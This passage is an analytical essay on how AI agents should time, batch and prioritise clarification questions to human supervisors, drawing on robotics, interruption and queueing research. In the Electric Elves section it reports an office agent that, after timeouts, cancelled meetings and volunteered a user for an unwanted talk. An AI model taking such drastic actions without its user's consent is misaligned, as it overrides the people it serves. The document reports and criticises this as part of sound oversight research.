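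When a hospital removes some alerts, the share that staff override can fall even if they pay no more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed irrelevant drug alerts. The same drop would occur if pharmacists had accepted 7 of every 100 alerts and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would then accept 7 of 50, or 14%, with no change in attention. To show that attention had improved, researchers would need to compare how many important alerts pharmacists caught before and after the change.

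### Questions that need a real answer

All of these studies measured how people respond to warnings, reminders or permission requests, which they can usually dismiss or approve with a click. To answer a clarification question such as "Which customers count as active?", a supervisor has to think at least long enough to write a reply. *The Fog of Warnings* offers some indirect support for a difference, because habituation carried over less from ordinary notifications to warnings when the warnings required a different kind of interaction.

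The same finding suggests that if a clarification question looks like the 40 permission requests before it, the supervisor may give it just as little attention. Habituation could then lead to a vague or incomplete reply, or to "whatever you think is best". None of these studies measured that, so applying the fall from 17% to 5% to clarification questions would be a guess.

The comparison is more reasonable when the agent suggests answers, because the supervisor can again reply with a click. Suppose the agent is unsure during the coding task whether to keep the invoices, so it asks and marks its own guess as recommended. A supervisor who clicks the recommendation without reading it just confirms the agent's guess, which is right 70% of the time. A careful answer saves 18 minutes on average, while a careless one saves nothing. If either kind of answer takes 5 minutes, asking is worthwhile only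 if the supervisor reads carefully at least 28% of the time (5/18).

Removing the recommendation might encourage the supervisor to read the question, but it makes careless replies more harmful. A supervisor who picks one of two options at random is right half the time, which is less often than the agent would be if it guessed. Asking is then worthwhile only if the supervisor reads carefully at least 57% of the time. A recommended answer is therefore safer with an inattentive supervisor, but it makes the inattention harder to detect, because a careless click looks the same as real agreement.

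## Waiting, acting and batching when the supervisor is remote

So far, the supervisor in the coding task has answered every question immediately. If the supervisor is in a meeting, asleep or reachable only over a bad radio link, the agent also has to decide how long to wait, what to do in the meantime and whether to save up its questions and ask them together.

### Slow links, absent people and missing context

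A slow or unreliable link to a remote supervisor delays every message, however attentive the supervisor is. This delay is often predictable, so the agent can plan around it. Each exchange repeats the delay, so one complete message is better than several short ones.

A supervisor who is busy or away causes a less predictable delay, because the agent usually doesn't know what the person is doing. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an office system whose users took 5 minutes on average to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on a handheld device. They took about two days to say whether they wanted to give a talk, because they needed longer to decide.

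A supervisor may also reply promptly but lack the agent's view of the situation. In *Robot, asker of questions*, Fong, Thorpe and Baur (2003) built a robot that asked "Can I drive through?" and attached a picture from its forward camera. They expected the picture to make the question clear, but one user still wanted to know what the robot proposed to drive through. They suggest marking the obstacle or the intended route on the picture. A coding agent has the same problem when it asks "Shall I reuse the existing function?" of someone who hasn't opened the file. Waiting longer doesn't help, so the agent has to send more context, which takes the supervisor longer to read.

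### A robot that asks and carries on

In ordinary remote driving, a person gives commands and the robot stops when it gets stuck. Fong, Thorpe and Baur propose an alternative, collaborative control, in which the robot does more of the driving itself and asks the person for help with seeing and judging. It can't count on that help, so some of its questions expire, and it carries on if it can do so safely.

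In *Multi-Robot Remote Driving With Collaborative Control* (2003), Fong, Thorpe and Baur had one operator use two robots to watch a room. A robot near the door detected movement, sent a picture with the moving area outlined, and asked whether this was an intruder it should follow. In the test it waited for an answer, but the researchers suggest that if none came after some time, it might do better to follow the person until told to stop. A robot that keeps waiting may permanently lose a real intruder, while the operator can easily call it off if it is following a colleague.

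In *Robot, asker of questions*, eight volunteers each spent about an hour driving a robot around a cluttered laboratory. A light blinked on their handheld screen when the robot had a question, and they had to stop driving to answer it. Some put off answering for long periods when the driving was difficult, while others stopped immediately every time. Three noticed that questions had disappeared unanswered. When the researchers reminded them that the robot kept a log, all three looked at it, but they rarely checked it again. An agent that goes ahead without a reply should therefore put its assumption where the supervisor will see it, such as at the top of the finished work.

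The robot's battery voltage fluctuated, so it asked about low power several times, and one user began ignoring the light because they thought it was probably the same question again. Another user, asked for a new temperature limit, said, "Okay, I'll set it really high so I won't be bothered again." She chose the limit to avoid more questions rather than on the basis of what temperature was safe.

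Fong and colleagues did not compare driving with and without questions, and they acknowledge that their interviews and observations can't show that this kind of dialogue always helps. The study is better evidence of how questions go wrong than of how much they help.

### What went wrong in the Electric Elves

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe describe Electric Elves, an office system that served their own research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had an agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and offered its user as a speaker. Its hardest job was deciding what to tell colleagues when its user might be late. The user was usually the best person to ask, but everyone else might have to wait in the meeting room until the user answered.

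The first version learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, and colleagues wasted their time in the meeting room. The researchers then added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself if its user didn't reply within 5 minutes. This worked better at first, but when the system ran around the clock it made four memorable mistakes:

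- It cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time limit had run out.
- It volunteered Tambe for a talk that he didn't want to give, again after a time limit.
- It cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- It delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by 5 minutes each time.

A longer time limit might have prevented some of these mistakes, but the larger fault was that when time ran out, Friday took a drastic action it wasn't competent to choose. It could instead have delayed the meeting once and asked again.

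Scerri and colleagues replaced the time limit with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps that specify who may decide, for how long, and what happens if they don't. In their notation, H(5)A means that the agent asks the human, waits up to 5 minutes and then decides for itself. A third kind of step, D, makes more time for the decision by changing the arrangements with other people, for instance by moving the meeting back 15 minutes. In HDHA, the agent asks, postpones, asks again and finally decides for itself.

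To compare strategies, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, how likely a reply is by any given time, how much the delay would harm everyone else, and how much disruption postponing would cause. Friday used these estimates to work out the best step in each of 2,800 possible situations for a meeting.

For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding at once scored 14.8 on the researchers' scale, asking before deciding scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive role, deciding at once and asking before deciding both scored 14.6, so asking gained nothing. Waiting indefinitely scored about −2 × 10^17, which exaggerates the harm a real meeting could do because the researchers assumed that the harm from delay grows exponentially.

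Postponing helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely, because the extra time makes no difference if the supervisor is about to answer anyway or won't answer at all.

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and it handled nearly 700 meetings. Scerri and colleagues report that it never repeated the four mistakes, and that its remaining errors were mostly about as minor as asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, but the three researchers were among the users and had no comparison group. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, so the planning may not account for all of the improvement. Some people also began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting.

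The full planner wasn't always necessary. Friday also had to decide when to stop collecting offers from possible speakers, and the circumstances hardly changed from week to week. Here, three lines of code that waited for the group's leader and then chose a speaker gave almost the same timing as the planner.

### How long to wait

An agent can decide whether to wait using three quantities: the value of the answer (G), the mean time until a reply (m), and the loss from each minute of delay (w).

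Suppose first that replies come at a constant rate, so that a reply is equally likely in every minute, however long the agent has already waited. In a short interval dt, the chance of a reply is dt/m. Waiting through that interval gains G · dt/m on average and costs w · dt, so waiting pays when

G/m > w, or G > wm

At a doubtful point in the coding task, the answer is worth 18 minutes of rework. If a minute of delay is as bad as a minute of rework (w = 1), the agent should wait when the mean reply time is 10 minutes, because waiting gains 8 minutes on average, but not when it is 30, because waiting then loses 12.

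Before it asks, the agent should also count the 5 minutes the supervisor will spend on the question. Asking and then waiting is worthwhile only if the mean reply time is below 13 minutes. Once the agent has sent a question it can't withdraw, the supervisor will spend those 5 minutes anyway, so waiting is worthwhile if the mean reply time is below 18 minutes.

The condition doesn't depend on how long the agent has already waited, so if waiting was right at the start, it is still right an hour later. An agent that will eventually give up should not have started waiting. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that if the chance of a reply stays constant and the harm from delay does not accelerate, an agent that has handed over a decision should leave it with the person. A deadline makes sense only when one of these assumptions fails.

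Delay wastes time at an increasing rate when other people begin to depend on the decision. Suppose each minute of delay wastes 1 minute of working time at first, but this rate doubles every half hour as colleagues run out of other things to do. If replies take 10 minutes on average, waiting is worthwhile until the rate reaches 1.8, which takes about 25 minutes. The agent should then act on its best guess.

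Silence is also evidence that the supervisor is away. In the Electric Elves, the mean reply time was 5 minutes for a supervisor at the desk and 60 minutes for one out with a handheld device. Suppose the two situations are equally likely. At first, each minute of waiting gains almost 2 minutes on average, because a quick reply is quite likely. After 7 minutes without a reply, the chance that the supervisor is at the desk has fallen from 50% to about 22%, and another minute of waiting gains only about 1 minute, so the agent should stop waiting.

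The right deadline depends on what is at stake. Suppose the agent must decide whether to delete some records permanently, has no safe alternative, and has a 0.7 chance of guessing right. If a wrong guess would cause 600 minutes of work, an answer is worth 180 minutes. In the example with the desk and the handheld device, the agent should then keep waiting until it gets a reply, because even an absent supervisor replies within an hour on average. A single 5-minute limit for every question is therefore too long for some decisions and far too short for others.

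Higher stakes can also lead an agent to ask fewer questions. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for coworkers' waiting time, Friday planned to ask in more situations at first and then in fewer. It had little reason to ask when the penalty was low, because its own mistakes did little harm, but when the penalty was very high it couldn't risk a slow reply.

### Working on a guess in the meantime

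While a question is pending, an agent can take provisional action, which is reversible work based on its best guess at the answer. If the guess has a 70% chance of being right, the agent loses an average of 0.3 minutes per minute of waiting, because it discards the work when the guess is wrong, compared with the full minute it would lose by idling.

This changes which questions are worth asking. With a mean reply time of 30 minutes, provisional work loses 9 minutes on average and the question itself takes 5, for a total of 14. Guessing without asking loses 18, so the agent should ask after all, though it shouldn't stop work to wait. The same calculation favours asking as long as

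5 + 0.3m < 18

which means a mean reply time of up to about 43 minutes.

These figures assume that the agent can discard the work instantly. If undoing it takes u minutes, the average loss is 0.3(m + u). For a 10-minute wait, provisional work is still better than idling unless undoing it takes more than about 23 minutes. A coding agent can keep that time short by working in a separate copy of the program. But the tests with delayed answers suggest that agents often fail to recover from a wrong start, so 0.3 minutes may be too low for questions about what the supervisor wants produced.

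An agent waiting for an answer should first do work that doesn't depend on it, because it won't have to throw that work away. It should then do provisional work, and idle only when everything left would be hard to undo.

It can be hard to tell which actions are reversible. Friday could always move a meeting back to its original time, so each delay may have looked harmless, but it couldn't give back the time of people who had rearranged their day. An email stops being provisional once the agent sends it, even if the agent can send a correction, because someone may already have acted on the original.

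### Saving questions up

Batching means holding several questions and asking them together, so that the supervisor spends the 3 minutes getting back to other work only once per batch. The table shows how batching changes the average totals in the coding task, again without counting any delay.

| Policy | Minutes of the supervisor's time | Minutes of rework | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the 5 doubtful questions separately | 25 | 45 | 70 |
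| Ask the 5 doubtful questions together | 13 | 45 | 58 |
| Ask all 20 questions separately | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ask all 20 questions together | 43 | 0 | 43 |

Asking every question is the worst of these policies when the questions arrive separately and the best when they arrive together. An answer at a safe point is worth 3 minutes, which is less than the 5 minutes a separate interruption takes but more than the 2 minutes the question adds to a batch.

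However, the long list can easily lose its advantage. Each of the 15 extra questions gains only 1 minute on average, and only if the supervisor answers carefully. If the agent follows every answer and more than one in 60 is wrong, an answer at a safe point is worth less than the 2 minutes it takes, and the agent should send only the five doubtful questions. A supervisor working through 20 questions, most with obvious answers, could easily make mistakes at that rate.

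The agent may not have all its questions at the start. Suppose they arise at an average rate of λ per minute and the agent sends whatever it has every T minutes. Each contact costs K, whatever the size of the batch, and each question costs h for every minute the agent holds it.

Contacts then cost K/T per minute. The agent collects λT questions in each interval and holds each for T/2 minutes on average, which costs hλT/2 per minute. The total is

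K/T + hλT/2

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −K/T² + hλ/2 = 0, so the best interval is

T = √(2K/(hλ))

The time spent answering doesn't affect the result, because the supervisor answers the same number of questions either way. Warehouse managers use the same formula to decide how often to reorder stock.

Suppose the agent has a new question every 10 minutes, so λ is 0.1, and each contact takes 3 minutes of the supervisor's time. The agent has plenty of other work, so it loses only 1 minute for every 15 that it holds a question, and h is 1/15. The best interval is √900, or 30 minutes, and an average batch contains three questions. Contacts and holding together take up 12 minutes per hour, compared with 18 if the agent interrupts the supervisor separately for each question.

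The interval doesn't have to be exact. Batching every 15 minutes or every hour, instead of every 30 minutes, would raise the time lost only from 12 to 15 minutes per hour. This tolerance helps because the 3 minutes per contact is an invented number. If each contact took up 12 minutes, the best interval would double to an hour.

If the agent can only do provisional work based on a guess with a 0.7 chance of being right, h rises to 0.3 and the formula gives an interval of about 14 minutes. That schedule would lose more than 25 minutes per hour, which is worse than asking each question as it arises. In general, a fixed schedule like this beats asking immediately only if the best interval collects more than two questions on average. Batching is therefore most useful to an agent that has many questions and doesn't urgently need the answers.

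### Choosing the moment

A fixed interval also ignores what the supervisor is doing when the batch arrives. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, tested four ways of timing interruptions:

- **immediate**, where the interruption takes over the screen as soon as it arises
- **negotiated**, where a brief flash announces it and the person chooses when to deal with it
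- **mediated**, where the computer holds it until the person seems less busy
- **scheduled**, where the computer delivers everything it has collected every 25 seconds

In the experiment, 36 people played a game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from a building. Small shape- or colour-matching puzzles interrupted them. The game carried on while a puzzle covered the screen, so people had to remember where the diplomats were.

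Negotiated interruptions gave the best results overall. Immediate ones were best only for finishing the puzzles quickly, and only slightly. Participants as a group saved reliably more diplomats with negotiated interruptions than with any other kind. For example, one participant whose scores McFarlane prints saved 80 diplomats with no interruptions, 65 with negotiated ones, 46 each with immediate and mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones.

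Mediation did not reliably save more diplomats than immediate interruption. The computer estimated how busy people were by counting the diplomats on the screen, which may have been too crude a measure. The statistical tests were also conservative, so they could have missed a small benefit.

The game is a poor model of most supervisors' work. Players received 80 puzzles in 4.5 minutes, or one every 3.4 seconds, and the game kept changing while they answered, which a document doesn't do. This hurt the scheduled method in particular, because each batch of puzzles kept people away from a game that needed constant attention. The result doesn't show that a half-hourly batch of questions would bother someone writing a report.

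Negotiated interruptions can also go unanswered, a weakness that the game could not reveal. Fong and colleagues' blinking light was a negotiated interruption, and some drivers put off the robot's questions or never noticed them. An agent that lets the supervisor choose when to answer still needs a plan for when no answer comes.

Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied a compromise called bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption*. If an alert arrives while the user is busy, the computer holds it until the user is free or a maximum delay has passed.

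Researchers examined the computer activity of 113 Microsoft employees over three working days. The employees set their own rules for what counted as busy, based on signs such as conversation near the computer. The researchers recorded 4,803 busy periods, which lasted 43 seconds on average. For two employees, they also compared a week of email with the record of busy periods. Delaying alerts by up to 4 minutes would have cut the number that arrived during busy periods from 20 to 4 for one employee and from 80 to none for the other.

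Horvitz and colleagues treat the length of a busy period as an upper limit on the wait. This is true for each message, but the average wait can exceed the average busy period because a message that arrives at random is more likely to fall in a long busy period than in a short one. With a standard deviation of 52 seconds in those lengths, the average wait would be about 53 seconds, which is the time an idle agent would lose. Holding the question is worthwhile if the better moment saves the supervisor about a third of the 3 minutes needed to resume other work.

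It is unclear whether it saves that much, because the researchers counted alerts and did not measure how well anyone worked. Busy periods of 43 seconds also suggest that many of the "free" moments were only pauses within the same task. A supervisor interrupted during such a pause would still have to return to a half-finished thought.

The maximum delay should depend on how much the agent loses by waiting. Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, develop a general method for choosing this limit. A few minutes is sensible for an agent that has stopped work. An agent that is busy with other parts of the task could hold a minor question until the supervisor next opens its report.

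### When questions should not wait for a batch

A batch of questions sent at the start of a task can cover only the gaps that the agent has already noticed. In HiL-Bench's database tasks, most gaps appeared only during the work. An agent should therefore explore the task before it sends its first batch and expect to send another later.

Batching also works badly when one answer determines the next question. Suppose the agent asks whether to keep invoices from closed accounts, and needs to know for how long only if the answer is yes. Adding "If so, for how long?" to the same message always takes 2 more minutes. Asking it later takes 5 minutes, but only if the agent needs it. If replies are immediate, the agent should include the follow-up only when the chance of needing it is above 40%.

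A remote supervisor changes this calculation because each later question adds another wait. If an idle agent has to wait 10 minutes for each reply, a separate follow-up takes 15 minutes, so it is worth including in the first message when the chance of needing it is above about 13%. With a two-day wait, the agent should include almost any follow-up it can foresee, unless the main question has many possible answers that each call for a different follow-up. Including ten follow-ups, nine of which the supervisor's answer will make irrelevant, would add 20 minutes to the message, so with a 10-minute wait the agent should ask the main question first.

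Agents should send urgent questions immediately and separately. A supervisor who receives a list of 20 questions may answer the trivial ones first and leave the important one until later. A long list also delays any other agent that needs the same supervisor. When several questions arose at once, the software on Fong and colleagues' robots chose the most critical one.

When an agent sees an irreversible step coming, it should ask its supervisor about it immediately, even if the step isn't urgent. It should then continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer and leave the step undone until the reply arrives. If a deadline forces a choice before then, it should take the action that is easiest to undo.

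## When several agents share one supervisor

A single agent waits only when its supervisor is slow or away. When several agents share a supervisor, a question from one can also delay the others, so whether it is worth asking depends partly on which other agents are waiting. Robotics researchers were working on this problem two decades before office workers began running several software agents at once.

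### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by how long a person can ignore it. A neglected robot gradually becomes less effective, for example because it drifts off course or stops at an obstacle. Its neglect time (NT) is the time until its effectiveness falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time (IT) is the time a person then needs to get it working properly again.

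One robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time. Dividing 1 by this fraction gives the fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a software agent works for 25 minutes, then asks a question that takes 5 minutes of its supervisor's attention, including the time the supervisor needs to get back into other work. The agent asks twice an hour, and the fan-out is 25/5 + 1 = 6. Six such agents would take up all of the supervisor's time, so a supervisor who wants half the day for other work can have only three. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, likewise use tolerance of neglect to calculate how much time a user has left for more robots or other tasks.

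A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down. If the agent in the example took 50 minutes to do the work it now does in 25, the fan-out would rise to 11, but each agent would get half as much done. They also imagine a robot that runs for a long time on instructions written in formal logic. If writing the instructions takes more time than the robot saves, the person is worse off.

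Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random and timed how long the robots made progress. This overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone, because users stepped in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end and often didn't trust it to solve small problems. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command, and divided that by interaction time to get the fan-out.

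The two versions differ when a robot stands still during the interaction. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but an agent stops when it asks a blocking question. The agent's activity time is therefore 25 minutes, and the second version gives a fan-out of 5. Both numbers are right because the supervisor can look after six agents, of which five are working and one is getting an answer.

Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots in more varied situations. If each extra agent added half a minute to every interaction in the example, the fan-out would fall from 6 to about 4.7.

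### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that agents take turns perfectly, each needing help just as the supervisor finishes with another. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, correct it by adding the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost track of the situation and hasn't noticed that the vehicle needs help. Cummings and Mitchell studied both causes of delay in a simulation where each operator supervised four unmanned aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft flew planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire.

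Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by up to 67%, mostly because of problems that operators had not noticed. In a highly automated version, where operators had to step in only for exceptions, the reduction was still 36%. Clarification questions at least alert the supervisor that an agent needs help. If an agent misunderstands its instructions without realising it, the supervisor gets no alert and can overlook the agent for as long as the operators overlooked an aircraft.

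### The queue for answers

Queueing theory gives an estimate of how long agents wait when the supervisor is busy. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, apply it to a remote pilot who handles the radio calls of several air taxis. In the simplest queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one person deals with them at an average rate μ. The time needed for each request varies randomly too. The mean time from a request to its completion is

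W = 1/(μ − λ)

A supervisor who needs 5 minutes per question can answer 12 an hour. If each agent asks 2 questions an hour, three agents ask 6, and the mean time to an answer is 1/(12 − 6) of an hour, or 10 minutes, half of it spent waiting for the supervisor to start. With five agents, the mean is 1/(12 − 10) of an hour, or 30 minutes. With six, questions arrive as fast as the supervisor can answer them, and the wait grows without limit.

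Six agents are too many even though the fan-out is 6, because questions arrive unevenly. The supervisor is sometimes idle and can't use that time to answer questions that come later. Six agents would fill all of the supervisor's time even if their questions arrived evenly, so there is no spare time to catch up.

In practice the queue grows less steeply, because an agent stopped by a question can't ask another. If n agents share the supervisor and each works for 25 minutes on average between questions, the mean time to an answer is

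T(n) = 5 × (1 + Q(n − 1))

where Q(n − 1) is the average number of unanswered questions when there is one agent fewer. This works because an agent that has just stopped finds, on average, the queue that the other agents would have formed without it. Each agent is stopped for a fraction T/(25 + T) of the time, so Q(n) = n × T(n)/(25 + T(n)). With one agent, T is 5 minutes and Q is 5/30, or about 0.17. With two, T is therefore 5 × 1.17, or about 5.8 minutes, and so on.

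| Agents | Minutes to an answer if agents keep asking | Minutes to an answer if agents stop and wait | Agents working, on average, if they stop and wait | Share of time the supervisor is busy if they stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 47% |
| 4 | 15 | 8.2 | 3.0 | 60% |
| 5 | 30 | 10.0 | 3.6 | 72% |
| 6 | no limit | 12.1 | 4.0 | 81% |
| 10 | no limit | 25.9 | 4.9 | 98% |

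The overload now leaves agents idle. Going from six agents to ten doubles the wait but adds less than one agent's worth of work, and the average number working can never exceed five. Agents that continue with other parts of their tasks while they wait lose less time, but they may run into new questions, which would bring the waits closer to those in the steeper column.

In Cummings and Mitchell's formula, the same figures give a corrected fan-out of 25/(5 + 3.2) + 1, or about 4, for four agents that stop and wait, because each question waits 3.2 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. With five agents the fan-out falls to about 3.5, so five is too many. This counts only the wait for a busy supervisor, not delays from problems the supervisor hasn't noticed.

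Experience with remote pilots also suggests not filling all of a supervisor's time. Saephan and Sadler cite research in which operators performed worse when they were busy more than 70% or less than 40% of the time. In the example, that favours three or four agents per supervisor.

Saephan and Sadler report that a NASA working group on this kind of supervision considers the number of agents less important than how often they need help. In the flight simulation that supplied their data, twelve licensed pilots managed either four or twelve air taxis, each of which had to make seven calls on a northbound flight. A call took about 14 seconds, yet with twelve aircraft the pilots rated their workload close to the top of the scale. They often used the wrong call signs and frequencies with both four and twelve aircraft.

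### When every agent asks at once

Saephan and Sadler treat the calls as random because the aircraft are at different stages of their flights, so the timing of one call is little help in predicting the next. That assumption fails when one event affects every agent.

When a power failure hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis froze and caused traffic jams, Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the failure cut power to nearly a third of the city. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requests a "confirmation check" before proceeding. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo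 eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over, and returned them to their depots in waves.

These checks are closer to permission requests than to clarification questions, because the car already has a rule for dark signals, but they cause the same delay. Waymo introduced them as a precaution when it began operating and says they worked during smaller outages.

A team that easily keeps up with its average load can still fall behind during such a spike. Suppose a remote team can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receives 6. If an outage raises the rate to 14 for an hour, the backlog reaches 240 requests, and a car that asks at that point waits 24 minutes. After the rate returns to 6, the team needs another hour to catch up. These figures are invented because Waymo doesn't say how many requests it received, how many people answered them, or how long the cars waited.

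A stopped car also holds up people who have nothing to do with the fleet. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports from a later hearing that at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and getting in the way of firefighters responding to two fires. Waymo said at the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so the people best placed to identify the most urgent car had trouble getting through.

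Waymo's remedy is to tell the whole fleet about power failures so that the cars can cross dark junctions more decisively. This answers the common part of the question for all the cars at once, but not the part that differs between junctions, such as whether a particular driver is about to give way. Similarly, a company with many coding agents could tell all of them about a broken test server as soon as the first one asks.

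### Searching, working or asking

An agent that considers only its own question will ask too often when others are waiting. At a doubtful point in the coding task, an answer is worth 18 minutes and takes 5 minutes of the supervisor's time. If three other stopped agents must wait for the supervisor to finish answering, each of them also loses 5 minutes. If a minute of an agent's time counts the same as a minute of rework, the question takes 20 minutes in total, which is more than the answer is worth, so the agent should guess.

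Wang and colleagues study this shared cost in a model where agents can't guess but can look for the missing fact. Each agent has one task with one missing fact, and may also have independent work that doesn't need that fact. In each period, an agent can search its records once, do one unit of independent work, or wait. The supervisor is available with probability a in each period and answers at most one question. A central program makes all the choices to minimise the total cost of delay, searches, interruptions and answers.

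As before, a single agent with no independent work left should count its failed searches to decide when to ask. After asking, it should keep searching whenever the supervisor is unavailable, as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

Here q(k) is again the chance that the next search succeeds after k have failed, and c is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the cost of an answer, η, and an average wait of 1/a periods at a cost of w per period.

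In Wang and colleagues' example, a period of delay and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the supervisor is available half the time. The records contain the fact with probability 0.6, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. An agent that has already asked should stop searching after five failures. When it should ask depends on the cost of interrupting the supervisor:

| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before asking |
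|---|---|
| up to 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

If an interruption barely disrupts the supervisor, the agent asks immediately and searches while it waits. If it would be very disruptive, the agent makes a sixth search before asking, because it might still avoid the interruption. It wouldn't make that search if its question were already pending.

**Why other work can make asking early better.** Wang and colleagues' model also shows how much an agent with other work can gain by asking sooner. Suppose an interruption, an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the supervisor is again available half the time. One search settles whether the records contain the fact, which has a probability of 0.5. The expected costs are:

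| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the supervisor is away |
|---|---|---|
| No independent work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of independent work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

In the second row, if the agent searches first, that period adds 1.1 to the total. Half the time the search succeeds, and the agent needs one more period for its work, which adds 1. Otherwise it asks and works while it waits, which adds 1 for the interruption, 2 for the average delay and 1 for the answer. The expected total is 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.60.

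If the agent asks first, the interruption and the first period add 2 to the total. Half the time, the supervisor answers during that period while the agent finishes its work, and the answer adds 1. Otherwise, the agent searches for the fact, which adds 0.1. It then needs one more period (adding 1) if it finds the fact, or two more periods and an answer (adding 3) if it doesn't. The expected total is 2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) = 3.55.

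The extra work adds 0.50 to the cost of searching first but only 0.25 to the cost of asking first, because the agent can work while the supervisor answers but not while it searches. In the example, this raises the chance that the supervisor has to answer from 50% to 75%. Wang and colleagues also found that when agents could search repeatedly, adding a unit of work raised the expected number of answers in at least 88% of the settings they examined.

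**Letting agents withdraw questions can increase the number the supervisor answers.** Asking first is the better choice here only because the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. If asking meant giving up the search, asking first would cost 4.00 and searching first 3.60, so the agent should search first. The option to withdraw lowers the best total from 3.60 to 3.55, but the supervisor answers more often. When agents could search repeatedly, this option always lowered the total cost, by 1.9% to 6.6% on average depending on the setting. In 19% to 40% of cases, it also raised the number of answers.

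Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses human attention. That is true in their model, but the supervisor may not welcome the result. In the example, the burden of interruptions and answers rises from 1.00 to 1.75, while that of delay and searching falls by 0.80. The supervisor gives up more attention so that the task finishes sooner, and the net gain is only 0.05. If an interruption counted as 1.2 instead of 1, the agent should go back to searching first.

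### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues prove that when several questions are waiting, no score computed from each task separately always gives the best order for answering them. For example, a supervisor could score each question by its urgency and by how likely the agent is to find the answer itself, then answer the highest-scoring question first, but this would not give the best order in every case.

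Their example has three agents with no other work and a supervisor who is always available. Each agent can find out with one search whether its records contain the fact. Searches, interruptions and answers take very little time or effort.

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the supervisor should answer A first, for an expected cost of 6.100 instead of 6.135. If C is also waiting and A and B are unchanged, the supervisor should answer B first, for an expected cost of 7.360 instead of 7.650.

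Only the supervisor can help C. If the supervisor answers A first, B's search will probably fail, and B and C will both still need an answer. If the supervisor answers B first, A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, and the supervisor can answer C next.

Such reversals are rare. Wang and colleagues generated thousands of random sets of three tasks of this kind. In the 3,942 sets with a clear preference between the first two tasks, adding the third reversed that preference in 2.0% and changed which task the supervisor should answer first in 0.8%. A team that uses a simple ranking would therefore usually choose the right question, even though no ranking is always right.

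### Putting a price on shared attention

The best plan for a whole group of tasks is hard to calculate because the number of possible situations multiplies with each added task. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) approximates that plan by solving only problems with one or two tasks.

Let V(i) be the lowest expected cost of task i when it has a supervisor to itself, and V(i, j) the lowest expected cost of tasks i and j when they share one. The price of sharing is

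Δ(i, j) = V(i, j) − V(i) − V(j)

PCP estimates the group's future cost by adding V(i) for every task and Δ(i, j) for every pair. In each period, it compares combinations of which question to send, which to answer, and whether each agent should search or work, then chooses the one with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

For example, suppose three stopped agents can get their answers only from a supervisor who is available half the time, and each period of delay loses 4, 2 and 1 units respectively. Each agent alone would wait 2 periods on average, for losses of 8, 4 and 2, or 14 in total. When two agents share the supervisor, the less urgent one waits 2 extra periods on average, which adds a loss of 4 for the first and second agents, 2 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. Adding these 8 units to the 14 gives an estimate of 22. This equals the true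 total, since answering in order of urgency gives average waits of 2, 4 and 6 periods and losses of 8, 8 and 6.

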